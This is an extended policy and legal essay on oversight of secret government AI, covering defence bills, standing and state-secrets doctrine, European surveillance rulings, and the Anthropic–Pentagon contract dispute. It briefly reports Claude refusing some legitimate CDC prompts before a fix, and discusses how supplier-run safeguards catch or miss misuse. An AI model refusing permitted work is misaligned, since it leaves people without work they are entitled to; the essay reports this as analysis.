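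Deeks also asks the executive for "radical transparency" about how it intends to use AI. The military would explain to the public why it uses AI in decisions, how this complies with international law, and perhaps how it tests its data. Patel thinks such explanations could be boilerplate or valuable, depending on their detail, but she is not optimistic because security agencies are habitually secretive. She wants Congress to require more specific disclosures, and has a good precedent in its requirement that the government consider declassifying important opinions of the secret court that oversees foreign intelligence surveillance. The published parts of these opinions have shown the public how some programmes work and whether agencies followed the court's orders.

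Patel also proposed publishing summaries of the lists of high-impact AI that President Biden's memorandum required agencies to keep, but President Trump has since revoked the memorandum. Congress could require the lists by statute. It could also set minimum staffing for the offices that check AI and have them report directly to its committees, as Patel recommends.

### The 2027 defence bill

Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act every year, and the one for fiscal 2027 could include much of what Deeks wants for weapons. The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its version in closed session and approved it 18 to 9, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*.

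The committee's text would write the Pentagon's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law and explain what it involves. Operators must be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control. The system must record the data and logic it used to select targets, the Arms Control Association reports. The Pentagon would have to keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The text would bar AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, so it was not trying to slow the department down.

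The target records and the repository address the problems that Deeks describes. After a strike on the wrong building, an inspector could check what the system had identified and compare the strike with earlier near misses. A list of incidents would also help legislators decide what to investigate. But a repository inside the Pentagon helps Congress only if its committees can read it. The text would also give the Pentagon's testing office more work while the administration was asking to cut that office's budget by two-thirds.

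The committee text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Their bill, which reached the Senate in June (U.S. Senate, 2026), sorts weapons into two levels by the danger they would pose to people if they failed. The Republican majority accepted the committee text before the main negotiations. Senator Elissa Slotkin told NOTUS this showed that both parties agreed on the need for limits that were "reasonable and not overly dictatorial" (NOTUS, *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

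The Arms Control Association considers the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in rival Democratic bills. But the committee's draft would still ban the use of AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). Slotkin's own bill would prohibit three uses, including domestic mass surveillance, according to the Office of Senator Slotkin's *AI Guardrails Act* (2026). Any of these rules would bind the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency, but not the FBI or the immigration agencies.

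The rival bills also have gaps. Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would restrict autonomous weapons but exempt semi-autonomous systems, non-lethal ones and those with a supposedly defensive purpose. Some arms control experts told the online magazine Responsible Statecraft that workarounds in the bills could make them ineffective. Gillibrand's bill would, however, ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. The committee text does not, so a president could launch on the basis of an AI-generated target list without breaking the committee's ban.

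The House passed its defence bill on 22 July. The bill would set up a programme to track and fix AI incidents and weaknesses across the Pentagon, from development to use in operations, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The programme's Democratic sponsor, Sara Jacobs, argued that an AI failure at the Pentagon could pull the country into a war (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Senate Democrats blocked debate in July, citing the Iran war and the bill's cost. Leaders of the two chambers went on to negotiate a joint text.

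Nobody had published that text by 5 December, so it was unknown whether the rules on human judgement, target records, nuclear launch and surveillance had survived. The day before, news emerged that negotiators had cleared three measures restricting sales of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and expected to release the bill within days (Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Support for the autonomous warfare command looked doubtful, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. Incident tracking probably has the best chance of surviving, because both chambers' drafts include it.

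If every Senate provision survives, Congress would in practice gain a legal standard against which to question officials. Even then, a person harmed by a badly tested weapon would not necessarily have a right to sue.

### The November 2026 elections

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said that AI and data centres strongly influenced their vote. From January, Democrats will run the committees and can demand documents and testimony that Republican chairs did not ask for. Senator Ed Markey has suggested that they will issue a large number of subpoenas.

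Incoming committee leaders have promised to investigate AI companies, chip exports, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. Democrats and outside groups also want to examine how federal agencies use AI surveillance tools. Many of the promised investigations concern companies, especially the chipmaker Nvidia. Hearings about companies are easier to hold in public, and more popular, than hearings about a classified targeting system.

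The new majority may not create the joint committee that Deeks recommends. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, had not ruled out the panel as of October. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, has not taken a position on a joint committee. A single committee could build a technical staff and track how several agencies use the same model, but the existing committees know those agencies better. Their chairs also have little reason to give up power.

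More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed an AI caucus that will use its contacts in industry and the intelligence community to find out why AI systems malfunction. The caucus can ask questions quickly but can't issue subpoenas.

Trump directed federal contractors to notify the White House when Congress requests information about their government work, and to work with it on those requests, according to Defense Daily's *Officials*. This could slow investigators down. Contractors train and run many of the models that the security agencies use, so they may hold records that Congress cannot get from the agencies. Democrats can investigate a secret programme and refuse to fund it, but they are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto, so new limits on the programme will probably need Trump's signature.

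### When secrecy is morally defensible

Immanuel Kant's *Perpetual Peace* (1795) contains a test for secret policies, now known as the publicity principle. An action that affects other people's rights is wrong if announcing the principle behind it would defeat its purpose. A ruler who signs treaties while secretly reserving a right to break them fails this test, because nobody would sign a treaty with a ruler who announced that policy. A policy can pass this test and still be unjust. Kant saw that an overwhelmingly powerful state has no need to hide its principles, since others can't resist them. A state with a decisive lead in AI might be in that position.

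Kant's test would condemn ambushes and undercover police work if it were applied to every detail of an operation. To avoid this, the political theorist Dennis Thompson suggests in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999) that citizens can debate and approve a secret policy's general terms while officials keep the details hidden, and that officials can reveal more later. For example, voters can allow the police to use unmarked cars without knowing which cars are unmarked.

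Suppose an army builds a secret AI tool that proposes targets. It could disclose that the tool exists, whether it proposes people as well as objects, who must approve each strike, and who investigates civilian deaths. It would keep secret the details of its sensors and the kinds of vehicle the tool fails to recognise.

A defence official could reply that disclosing even the general terms helps an enemy. If the army announces that an officer checks every target, the enemy can send out decoys until the officers are exhausted. If it announces that the tool never proposes targets near schools, the enemy can park missile launchers beside schools.

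The reply has some force, but enemies already know many of the general terms. The law of war protects schools whether or not an army uses AI, and some fighters already exploit that protection. The United States has published its directive on autonomous weapons, and its officials have boasted about how many targets Maven helped strike. They evidently didn't think disclosing this much would do serious military harm.

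Numerical limits are much harder to publish. If the army reveals how many civilian deaths it will accept to kill a senior commander, the commander can surround himself with more civilians than that. But citizens can hardly judge the policy without knowing roughly what the limit is. The best compromise is probably to show the limit to a legislative committee during the war and to the public afterwards.

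Other secrets mainly protect officials from their own voters. Suppose the tool counts every adult man who enters a particular building as a fighter. An enemy might gain a little from knowing this, but officials would have a stronger reason to hide it if they expected the public to be appalled. Under Kant's principle, a policy is wrong if it depends on being hidden from people who would rightly reject it. This principle also protects the men who enter the building. Thompson's proposal protects them less, because they are usually foreigners and have no vote on the general terms.

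Public approval can also go out of date. Engineers may retrain the tool a month later, and it may begin to propose targets that the published terms rule out. Someone outside the army would have to compare the tool's proposals with those terms while the tool is in use. Australia's committee could not make that comparison even after the war, because the law bars it from reviewing particular operations.

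## Whether members of the public can go to court

Suppose Ruth, an American citizen, repairs aircraft for a private company. When she flies home from a holiday abroad, border officers detain her overnight and release her without explanation. Her employer hears about it and dismisses her. She believes a secret AI system picked her out of bulk travel and phone records by mistake. She wants compensation for her lost wages and a court order to correct whatever the system recorded about her.

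Several American laws may protect Ruth. The Constitution limits detention, and the Privacy Act of 1974 restricts how agencies keep and share records about people. But she first has to get a court to hear her case.

### Standing

Standing is the requirement that a person show a concrete injury of their own before a court will hear their case. In American federal courts, the person must also trace the injury to the conduct they are challenging and show that a ruling could remedy it.

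The leading case on secret surveillance is *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA*. Lawyers, journalists and human rights groups challenged Section 702 because they feared that the government would collect their messages to foreign contacts. By five votes to four, the U.S. Supreme Court (2013) held that they lacked standing because the harm was not "certainly impending". The majority reasoned that, for the harm to occur, the government would have to target the contacts, choose Section 702 over its other powers, get the secret surveillance court's approval, intercept the contacts' messages, and catch the plaintiffs' own messages among them. In dissent, Breyer (2013) replied that the interception was as likely as most future events that people predict by common sense.

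Ruth is better placed than those plaintiffs because she has already suffered her injury. But it is hard for her to trace the injury to the AI system, because the officers might have acted on a tip or confused her with someone else. The majority in *Clapper* said that even proof of interception would not have been enough, since the government could have used a different power to intercept the messages.

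Ruth could ask the government to tell the judge privately whether the system had flagged her. The majority in *Clapper* rejected this idea. It said that plaintiffs must prove their own standing, and that a terrorist could otherwise sue to find out whether he was under surveillance, since he could infer the answer from whether the judge dismissed the case. Rochelle Bobroff of the Constitutional Accountability Center, a liberal advocacy group, called the proof requirement a catch-22 because the government would not tell people whether it was watching them. The worry about tipping off a terrorist is weaker in Ruth's case because her detention has already shown her that officials were interested in her.

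A flag may not count as an injury if nobody acts on it. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit agency's name-matching software wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only 1,853 of them claim damages for this, because theirs were the only reports the agency had sent to other businesses. Ruth would therefore have to show that the border officers or her employer received the flag.

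The closest real case to hers began in 2017. Ahmad Zaidan, an Al Jazeera journalist who had interviewed Osama bin Laden, had found his name in a leaked document from SKYNET, an American programme that searched communications and travel data for likely terrorists. He sued because he believed that being flagged by SKYNET had put him on a list of people the United States might kill. In *Zaidan v. Trump*, a judge of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let him rely on the leaked document but dismissed his claim because he had not shown that anyone moved names from SKYNET to the kill list.

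Another journalist, the American Bilal Abdul Kareem, sued with Zaidan. He had survived five air strikes in Syria in three months. The judge initially found that he had standing, but the appeal court disagreed. In *Kareem v. Haspel*, Judge Karen Henderson (2021) wrote that several armed forces were fighting in the area at the time, so the near misses did not make it plausible that the United States had targeted him. The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal without giving a reason, according to Reprieve's *US Supreme Court rejects journalist Bilal Abdul Kareem's 'kill list' lawsuit*. Unlike Zaidan, who had evidence of a flag but not of its consequences, Kareem and Ruth have evidence only of possible consequences.

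AI makes standing the hardest requirement to establish. In 2005, police at San Francisco airport detained Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian student at Stanford, because an FBI agent had filled in a form incorrectly. She won her case in 2014, after a trial revealed the agent's mistake. If a model had produced Ruth's score and a second system had combined it with others, there might be no agent to question. The officers who detained her might not know that AI had contributed, and the agency would hold any software logs that could settle the matter.

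Plaintiffs do better when the government's conduct reveals that they are on a list. A person whom airlines repeatedly turn away has good evidence of being on the No Fly List. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously let one such man continue his suit even though the government had removed him from the list.

### The state secrets privilege

Suppose a whistleblower sends Ruth a log showing that the model flagged her and that the officers received the flag. She now probably has standing, but the government can invoke the state secrets privilege, which lets it withhold evidence from a civil case if there is a reasonable danger that disclosure would harm national security. The head of the agency must claim the privilege formally, and a judge decides whether it applies. Sometimes the judge dismisses the whole case because the parties cannot argue it without the withheld evidence.

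Henderson recounts that, before Kareem's appeal, the government gave the trial judge classified statements that his lawyers did not see. The judge dismissed the case after concluding that there was no feasible way to continue without risking secrets. The appeal court instead ordered dismissal for lack of standing, so it never decided whether the trial judge had applied the state secrets privilege correctly.

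The leak might not help Ruth overcome the privilege. Abu Zubaydah, a Guantánamo detainee whom the CIA had tortured, sought testimony from two former CIA contractors for a Polish criminal investigation. News reports and the European Court of Human Rights had already identified Poland as the site of a secret CIA prison. The U.S. Supreme Court held in 2022 that officially confirming the location could still harm national security. Similarly, the government could refuse to confirm that Ruth's leaked log was genuine.

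A day later, in *Federal Bureau of Investigation v. Fazaga* (2022), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a possible way around the privilege. Muslims in California had accused the FBI of illegal surveillance. As SCOTUSblog explains, the law on foreign intelligence surveillance lets a judge examine secret material in private to decide whether surveillance was legal. A lower court had held that this procedure replaced the privilege, but the Supreme Court disagreed, partly because the law does not mention the privilege. Congress could reverse this result by amending the law to say that the procedure replaces the privilege.

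### Government immunity

The American government is immune from lawsuits unless Congress has consented to them. The Administrative Procedure Act contains the main consent to suits seeking court orders against agencies. The Act excludes "military authority exercised in the field in time of war", but the judge in *Zaidan* doubted that this covered a decision in Washington to put someone on a list. The same reasoning might allow a challenge to how officials configure a targeting system.

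Ruth also wants money, which that Act does not provide. The Privacy Act allows damages for lost wages if an agency intentionally or wilfully breaks certain rules, including one on keeping accurate records. But it lets agencies exempt many intelligence and police files from those rules.

The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the federal government over negligence by its employees and false arrest by its officers. The Act makes an exception for discretionary acts, where the rules left officials a choice and the choice was of a kind that involves policy. Deciding how suspicious a pattern must be before a model flags a traveller is probably such a choice, so the government would be immune even if officials chose badly. But if a binding rule required staff to check every match against a second record and they failed to, the exception would not apply, because the rule left them no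 choice.

Executive rules can matter indirectly in court, even when they state that they create no rights, because a specific instruction can help a plaintiff show that officials had no discretion. President Trump may therefore have widened the government's immunity when he replaced the Biden framework's minimum practices with a general duty to test.

It is unclear how far the discretionary exception protects officials who act against the wrong person. In 2017, FBI agents in Atlanta raided the wrong family's house after relying partly on a GPS device. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the Supreme Court revived the family's suit but told the lower court to reconsider whether the exception barred it.

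The Tort Claims Act also excludes claims arising from combatant activities in wartime and claims arising in foreign countries. Either exclusion would probably bar the families of the children killed in Minab from suing under the Act. Ruth could try to sue the border officers personally for violating the Constitution, but the Supreme Court has made such suits almost impossible to win in national security cases.

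### DeShaney and harm by private parties

Ruth's employer decided to dismiss her. The constitution generally does not require the government to protect her from that decision, even if officials knew that their system made mistakes and that employers could act on them. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), social workers left a young boy, Joshua, with his father despite two years of reports that the father was abusing him. The father then beat Joshua so severely that he suffered permanent brain damage. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the constitution's guarantee of due process restrains the state itself and does not require it to protect people from one another.

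The state does owe some protection to people in its custody, and many lower courts recognise a duty when officials create or increase a danger. *DeShaney* would not block Ruth's claim over her detention, because officials detained her themselves. It matters more when criminals harm someone with an AI model that officials knew was dangerous. The victim would generally need a statute that allows a claim, because the constitution would not help.

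### American lawsuits in 2025 and 2026

In October 2025, three labour unions, including the United Auto Workers, sued the State Department and the Department of Homeland Security over AI surveillance. Their suit is the furthest along of its kind. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which represents the unions, says the government uses AI to monitor visa holders' social media for views it dislikes. The unions argue that this violates the right to free speech and has frightened members away from union activity.

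The U.S. government (2026) argued that immigration law barred the suit and that the unions lacked standing. Judge Alvin Hellerstein rejected both arguments on 1 October 2026. He found that immigration law did not apply because the unions were not contesting anyone's deportation, according to Clough's *Feds Can't Ax Unions' Suit Over AI Monitoring Of Noncitizens* (2026). He also found that the unions had standing for themselves and on behalf of their members. By mid-November, no court had granted them relief, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *International Union, United Automobile, Aerospace and Agricultural Implement Workers of America*.

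The ruling shows that surveillance can cause an injury before officials punish anyone. A unanimous Supreme Court decision in April reached a similar conclusion. Greenfield, Henthorne and colleagues (2026) explain in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* that a demand for a charity's donor records injured the charity because it would deter donors, even though no court had yet enforced it. The unions' lawyers sent Hellerstein that decision within a week. But this kind of injury depends on people knowing about the surveillance, so a programme that officials boast about is easier to challenge than one they keep secret.

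Another suit, filed in July 2026, relies on the Privacy Act. EPIC and three people who had observed immigration agents accuse Homeland Security of keeping secret records on such observers, according to Common Dreams' *Lawsuit Challenges Trump's Illegal Spying and Retaliation Targeting ICE Monitors*. The department allegedly identified them with facial recognition and other tools.

Related cases about bulk data have had mixed results. FedScoop's *Judge rejects move to dismiss case on DOGE access* reports that a Virginia judge let EPIC continue its suit over access to federal personnel and Treasury records by DOGE, the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk started. In a case between unions and the government over Social Security records, Law & Crime's *Unions notch discovery win in DOGE case* reports that an appeal court lifted an order against DOGE's access in April 2026. The trial judge then let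 the unions demand evidence, after the government admitted giving the court inaccurate information.

A Washington judge went further and struck down a Justice Department policy of checking voter rolls against immigration databases, according to Law360's *DOJ Policy Checking Voters' Immigration Status Banned*. These three cases were not about AI, and none of the suits from 2025 and 2026 described here challenges a classified intelligence or military system.

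### The same case in Europe

People in the 46 countries that have joined the European Convention on Human Rights can rely on it in court. In *Klass v. Germany* (1978), five German lawyers and officials challenged a law that allowed secret phone tapping. The European Court of Human Rights let them complain without proving that anyone had tapped their phones, because secrecy would otherwise prevent any challenge. It then ruled against them because it found Germany's safeguards adequate.

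The court has since qualified this rule. If a country offers an effective remedy, an applicant must show that their circumstances put them at risk of surveillance. Ruth could probably do so by pointing to her detention.

In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), campaigners and journalists challenged Britain's bulk interception of internet traffic. They did not have to prove that analysts had read their messages. The court allowed bulk interception in principle but required safeguards at every stage, including independent authorisation at the start and independent review afterwards. It found that Britain had violated the right to privacy, partly because ministers, rather than an independent body, had approved the warrants.

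The ruling treats the intrusion as more serious at each stage, from collecting messages to searching them to having analysts examine them. That sequence may not suit AI, because a frontier model could assess the contents of every message during the search, before an analyst examined any of them. It is unclear how much protection a court would require then.

In Britain, Ruth could complain to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears cases against the intelligence agencies and charges no fee. She would not have to prove an agency had watched her. The tribunal can assume her allegations are true, decide the legal questions in public, and then examine the agency's files in private. If she wins, it can order the agency to destroy data and pay compensation. If she loses, it normally tells her only that it made no determination in her favour, so she would not learn whether the agency had watched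 her lawfully or not at all.

This method addresses the concern in *Clapper* about tipping off terrorists, because people under lawful surveillance get the same reply as people under no surveillance. But losing claimants learn so little that it is hard to judge how well the tribunal works. The tribunal began work in 2000 and first ruled against the intelligence agencies in 2015.

European law also requires the state to provide some protection from private harm. In *Osman v. United Kingdom* (1998), a teacher obsessed with a pupil shot the boy and killed his father after the family had complained to the police. The European Court held that police must take reasonable steps when they know, or ought to know, of a real and immediate risk to an identified person's life. It found that the police had not failed in this duty, so the standard is hard for claimants to meet. AI could trigger the duty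 more often, because police would find it hard to deny knowing of a risk if their own model had correctly warned that one man was about to attack his neighbour.

The duty in *Osman* concerns threats to life, so it would not cover Ruth's dismissal. But the court has also required states to protect workers' privacy. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), it ruled against Romania because Romanian courts had not adequately protected a man whose private employer had monitored his messages and dismissed him. Ruth might build on that case if her employer had used the government's data about her.

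In 2020 a Dutch court struck down the rules behind SyRI, a government system that combined official records to look for possible benefit fraud. Campaigners and two individuals brought the case. The court held that the rules violated the right to privacy, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. An American plaintiff would struggle to prove a link to a hidden model, but in the Dutch case secrecy counted against the government, which had failed to justify it. However, the case was about welfare, where governments have weaker reasons for secrecy than in intelligence.

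### Whether judges should decide security cases

Defenders of internal oversight object that judges are mostly unelected and know less than the agencies, so a mistaken ruling could get people killed. American courts accept part of this argument through the political question doctrine, under which they leave some decisions to the elected branches. In Kareem's case, the trial judge refused to decide whether his alleged place on the kill list followed the president's guidelines. But she was willing to hear his claim that, as a citizen, he had a constitutional right to give his side first, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. District Court Holds U.S. Citizen Can Challenge His Inclusion* (2018).

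Her distinction is useful. A judge is poorly placed to decide how many innocent travellers an agency should stop to catch one attacker, but needs much less military knowledge to decide whether the agency confused Ruth with someone else or skipped a required check. The argument about elections is also weaker when legislators have told courts to hear such cases, as the British parliament did when it created the tribunal.

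In some British cases that depend on secret evidence, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate sees the evidence and argues for the person who is not allowed to see it. Since 2015 the American surveillance court has also been able to appoint cleared outsiders to challenge the government's arguments.

Closed hearings allow courts to review security decisions, but they are less fair than an open trial and do not guarantee that the court will discover the truth. Once special advocates have seen the secret evidence, they generally cannot discuss it with the person they represent, so Ruth's advocate could not ask her about a suspicious phone call. The advocate would also need an engineer with security clearance to test the model. Judges depend heavily on the agency's honesty. In 2025 MI5, Britain's domestic security service, apologised for giving false evidence to the High Court and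 the tribunal in a case about one of its informants.

### How far the claim holds in each jurisdiction

In the United States, the government owes the public almost no enforceable duty over secret security programmes. Ruth has rights, but without a leak she probably could not get a court to apply them. The government does owe enforceable duties over programmes that officials have made public, as the unions' case shows, and over lists that people can detect from their effects. A company such as Anthropic can also get to court more easily when it can point to an official decision against it.

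In Britain, people can ask an independent tribunal to apply surveillance law to the intelligence agencies without first proving that anyone watched them. This makes the agencies' duty enforceable, though a person who loses may never know why. Foreigners can use this route too. In *Wieder and Guarnieri v. United Kingdom* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights held that Britain owed privacy duties to two people abroad whose communications its agencies might have intercepted in Britain.

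Elsewhere in Europe, the answer depends more on national courts. Germany's constitutional court, which limited police data analysis in 2023, can strike down a law. The EU Court's data rulings bind member states when those states make companies hand over data. The European Court of Human Rights can find a violation but cannot repeal a national law, and it is slow. It took almost eight years to decide *Big Brother Watch*, and by then Britain had replaced the law.

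## Whether AI companies can limit what governments do

In 2026, American courts heard two cases brought by Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had banned it from military work. If suppliers could enforce such refusals, they might protect people who can't challenge government programmes themselves, such as Ruth, whose case American courts might never hear.

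### Contractual and technical limits

A contractual limit is a term in the supplier's contract that forbids a use. The model may still be able to do the forbidden task, so the limit works only if the customer complies. To set a technical limit, the developer trains the model to refuse certain requests or adds software that blocks them.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic limits the commercial version of Claude by training the model, setting a usage policy, and running safeguards that can detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a weaker safeguard that recorded risk scores but couldn't intervene, and Anthropic couldn't see the scores. The usage policy for the Pentagon was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic had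 no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

Technical limits don't depend on the customer's honesty, but they can block legitimate work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts. Anthropic and its partners then worked with the government to fix the problem.

Contractual and technical limits on a government's use of AI are not duties to the public. In Hohfeld's terms, a contract gives the supplier a claim against the government, which the supplier can waive. Other people usually can't sue over a broken contract unless the parties meant to give them that right. A technical limit creates no duty at all, just as a speed limiter on a lorry may protect pedestrians without giving them a claim against the driver.

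### How the Pentagon and Anthropic fell out

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public. They allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and weapons development, according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026). But they had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

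That autumn, during talks about putting Claude on the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, officials asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses", a term that lets a government use a supplier's AI for anything the law does not forbid. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an equivalent term in every Pentagon contract for AI services.

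Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two refusals in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research. The company thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. It also argued that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

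Michael later complained that Anthropic wanted a role in military decisions. He said its leaders had told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it needed an exception. He also objected to an Anthropic executive asking a software vendor about Claude's use in an overseas operation, which media reports identified as the capture of Maduro. Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

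On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might compel it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential goods. Together, the threats implied both that Claude was too dangerous to use and that the government could not do without it. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

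The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence. The Iran campaign began a day later, with Claude still part of Maven. On 3 March Hegseth signed the formal designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk under two statutes. The next day, Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

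### Judge Lin's ruling in California

Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco ruled on the designation made under 10 U.S.C. 3252. That statute lets the defence secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive systems to reduce the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert them. Lin held that Congress had meant covert attacks, and that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms.

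She also found that the government had violated Anthropic's First Amendment right to free speech by retaliating against it for its public criticism. The government's whole justification was a four-page memo by Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. Pentagon rules required a different official, the under secretary for intelligence, to assess the risk.

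Lin held that the government should have given Anthropic notice and a chance to respond before banning it. A response might have corrected a basic error in Michael's memo, which warned that Anthropic could disable Claude during an operation. In court, Anthropic gave evidence that it could not change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government offered no evidence to the contrary.

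The government's lawyer was reluctant to say whether ending a contract solely to stop criticism of the president would be unconstitutional, but Judge Lin thought the answer was obvious. She made her earlier temporary order against the bans permanent and refused to pause it even briefly, according to National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026). But she wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose its AI supplier. Her ruling stopped the government from punishing Anthropic but did not require the government to accept the company's terms.

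### The appeal court's ruling in Washington

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation two to one. Hegseth had made it under 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chain security. The two statutes have similar wording, but the courts decided the cases on the differences.

| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
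| Who may pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they may do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Result | Designation struck down | Designation upheld |

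Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks. He had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant under this statute. The majority also accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It held that the government had a legitimate need to act quickly, and so could act first and hear Anthropic's objections afterwards.

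Judge Karen Henderson, who had written the opinion against Kareem, dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list of hostile acts and should cover only acts of the same kind. She warned that the majority's reading would let the government designate any contractor that enforced a lawful restriction the government disliked. National Law Review gives the example of a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay, because it could also deny the government the use of a product.

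ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. That is plausible for the two statutes but harder to accept for the First Amendment, because the courts drew opposite conclusions from the same events. Lin thought Anthropic's public criticism had provoked the punishment, while Katsas attributed it to the refusal of a contract term. The Pentagon had worked happily with Anthropic for years despite the company's advocacy, which supports Katsas, and despite the same restrictions, which supports Lin.

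The majority's reasoning also conflates contractual limits with technical ones. Anthropic had refused to delete two contractual limits, which can't make a model stop working. The danger Katsas described comes from technical limits. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the court relied on Anthropic's training of the model, the company's theoretical ability to send updates, and some past refusals that it had since fixed. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests. If such training counts as manipulation, signing the Pentagon's contract would not have removed the risk, and the government could choose which developers to designate.

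Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. No news outlet had reported a decision by early December. Until the court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work for the Pentagon, but civilian agencies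 may use Claude.

### What other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The part of the contract it published the next day allowed the Pentagon to use the model for all lawful purposes, but barred the model from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. The government's own rules already forbade most of what this clause forbids. OpenAI said the contract referred to the rules as they stood at signing, so its limits would still apply if the Pentagon later loosened Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons.

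A few days later, after public criticism, OpenAI announced stronger wording on surveillance. The Pentagon agreed not to use the system intentionally for domestic surveillance of Americans, including by tracking them with personal data bought from companies. Intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. The word "intentionally" leaves room for surveillance that officials describe as incidental. Still, the Pentagon had accepted a limit close to one it had just banned Anthropic for insisting on.

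OpenAI also relied more on technical limits. It said it would run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its own safety software and involve security-cleared staff. In a leaked memo to his employees, Amodei called the deal's safety layer "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor on the day it took his customer, but the disagreement is substantive. A supplier that runs its own safeguards can notice some misuse, whereas Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do. However, safeguards work poorly when each request looks harmless on its own.

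Google's classified contract allows any lawful government purpose, according to press reports from April 2026. It reportedly also states that the AI "should not be used" for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives Google no right to veto lawful decisions. If the reports are right, Google would struggle to enforce these principles. In February, Hegseth had told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised Anthropic's concerns.

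### Data that agencies buy without a warrant

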